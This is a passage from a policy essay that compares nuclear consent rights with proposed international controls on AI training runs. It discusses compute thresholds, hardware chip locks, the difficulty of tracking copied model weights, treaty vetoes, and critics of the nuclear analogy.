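Their own threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is much harder to police. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach it in 29 days, and a declared one with 100,000 could reach it in seven hours. No diplomatic response is that quick, which helps explain why the draft puts inspectors inside the data centres. It also prohibits unmonitored clusters larger than 16 H100s. The group calculates that a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the threshold, even with fast 8-bit arithmetic. These rules are meant to lengthen *c* for the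 chips that inspectors cannot see and shorten *w* for those they can.

The largest uncertainty is *D*, because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. The IAEA, by contrast, can plan its inspections around 8 kg of plutonium. If the true figure for computation were half the assumed one, every time in the table would also halve.

### A key that works

The response time *r* depends on what the second authority can do. Refusing to sell more chips would hurt a developer later, but it would not stop a run on chips already installed. Someone in the host country would have to turn off the computers. The United States had the same weakness over Tarapur's fuel, because the fuel was in India's storage ponds.

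Engineers might be able to change this for chips. Belfield describes a design in which each chip needs a regular signed certificate from another party and slows down or stops without one. If two governments had to sign, neither could complete the run alone. Unlike the nuclear consent right, the requirement would be a real second key, and *r* could shrink to hours.

No such system is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals rely on mechanisms, such as chips that meter or limit their own use, that do not yet exist in a form good enough for regulators. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic experts think that hardware able to verify compliance between rival states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. Finke discusses schemes in which countries hold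 the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but his own analysis assumes that they do not. Without such schemes, he expects countries to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Even if the technology worked, partners might not want it. A government that could stop a dangerous run in another country could also stop that country's hospitals and banks from using AI, unless the chips could block one without blocking the other. That would give buyers a strong reason to look for chips without a lock.

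### Copies and predictions

Model weights are much harder to keep track of than plutonium. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, if imperfectly, and any theft reduces the amount left. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Copying it would leave the original intact, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The right to demand material back would be useless for weights, because the other side could keep a copy.

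Belfield partly answers this objection. He accepts that a finished model is intangible, but points out that making one takes very expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity, so governments can control the training even if they cannot control the result. This is a good argument for requiring approval before a run, but it offers little help afterwards. As Hatz notes, the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. The United States still had a say over the plutonium after reprocessing, whereas a second authority might never get another chance to intervene after a training run.

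That makes the first decision more important, but officials are poorly placed to make it. Engineers can calculate roughly how much plutonium spent fuel will contain, but Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. They use the amount of computation as a substitute because governments can measure it. There is no agreement on how much computation is too much. The thresholds Scholefield and colleagues collected from other proposals run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

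Carpenter and Ezell give a more general reason for caution. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide what a company may do next. It works for medicines because the product is a particular molecule, scientists know most of the ways it might cause harm, and regulators can see whether a company has tested it. AI fits these conditions badly because the product is hard to define exactly, the possible harms are less well understood, and many companies may have a part in building and using a model. Approval before training is also difficult because there is no model yet to test.

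Approving a run in stages would meet this last objection, but only as far as the tests are reliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not think its evaluations could certify a system as safe. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon if it can't answer hard questions about biology, but isn't necessarily dangerous if it can.

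With evidence like this, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Under case-by-case consent, a worrying but ambiguous result would stop the run until the developer had satisfied both authorities. The same result would probably change nothing under programmatic consent, because the second authority would have to show that the case was exceptional. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI. They expect better tests and experience with milder rules to remove some of the obstacles. A government that wanted to require approval could gain that experience by starting with reports and audits.

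### Whose approval it is

The United States holds its consent right as a supplier with its own interests, and the right does not restrict what the country does at home. Most of the AI proposals are meant to be fairer, with an international standard that also applies to the countries with the most advanced developers.

A neutral body could more easily defend a refusal, because nobody could accuse it of protecting its own companies. But it would have no chips to withhold, whereas the United States could withhold uranium from India.

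Belfield proposes that the countries that make chips act on the agency's findings. He thinks chips suit this purpose better than nuclear goods. Each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Advanced chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough to ignore its suppliers for long. India, by contrast, already held more than 200 tons of American fuel when the supply became doubtful.

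The scheme would still depend on governments' willingness to punish allies, and the renewals at Tokai suggest that Washington would find it hard to cut off chips to Japan or Britain. It would also be hard to withhold American-designed chips from American companies, so the sanction would have the least effect on the developers most likely to produce a dangerous model.

The draft treaty gives the United States and China a veto over each other's runs. Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors' decision and does not limit their reasons for refusing. Unlike the Japanese and European nuclear agreements, it does not prohibit seeking a commercial advantage. Chinese inspectors could therefore hold up an American run just to help Chinese companies. The United States could do the same in return, which might discourage both from trying. Other countries would have no such protection, because their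 runs would need American and Chinese approval but they would have no vote on anyone else's.

They might well see this as a way for two powers to keep their lead. Hatz writes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear energy, because it appeared to preserve American dominance. China could object to the allied schemes for the same reason. Belfield thought an agency of American allies was more likely than one that included China, and O'Keefe wanted the allies to form the core of his agency. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem with China but admit that neither Beijing nor Washington yet has the will to sign.

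### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Some critics think the whole approach is mistaken. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, gives three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI also has no input that governments can withhold as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. Finally, AI becomes more useful by degrees, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't.

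The first reason is a stronger objection to treating all AI like a weapon than to controlling a single step. The United States could claim a right of consent over reprocessing without claiming one over every reactor. A rule for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would likewise not restrict most uses of AI. O'Keefe agrees that AI chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, but still thinks the largest developers need regulating.

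The second reason is stronger. Belfield's figures show that a few companies dominate the chip supply, but the commentary argues that this will not last. Smugglers have already moved advanced chips to China, and export controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own. Nuclear history supports the critics, since American leverage over Euratom shrank once European companies could enrich uranium themselves. A second approval that relied on American chips could weaken in the same way. But by then the United States had influenced its partners' nuclear programmes for decades, and even a few years of influence over AI might be worth having.

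The third reason makes thresholds look arbitrary, because a run just above the limit may be hardly more dangerous than one just below it, though that is true of many legal limits. The same reason weakens the timely-warning test more, because the test assumes that the danger begins at a particular moment. If a model becomes gradually more dangerous as it trains, officials would have to choose the point from which they count, and two governments could easily choose differently.

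Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds. She accepts many of the differences, including the speed of AI development, the leading role of private companies and the lack of agreement about the risks, but thinks researchers can learn from nuclear history without copying its institutions. They can draw on it for concepts for thinking about rivalry between great powers, see what has failed, and discuss ambitious ideas more easily. They also learn something useful when they find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

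This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it is hard to test, because a comparison counts as useful whether or not the policy would carry over to AI. It does not show that an "IAEA for AI" would work, and Hatz doesn't claim that it would. The critics object mainly to building AI policy on nuclear institutions, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The AI Frontiers commentary recommends, among other bodies, the International Civil Aviation Organization as a better model. It sets common standards for national aviation regulators, and Trager and colleagues had already modelled their certification scheme on it in 2023.
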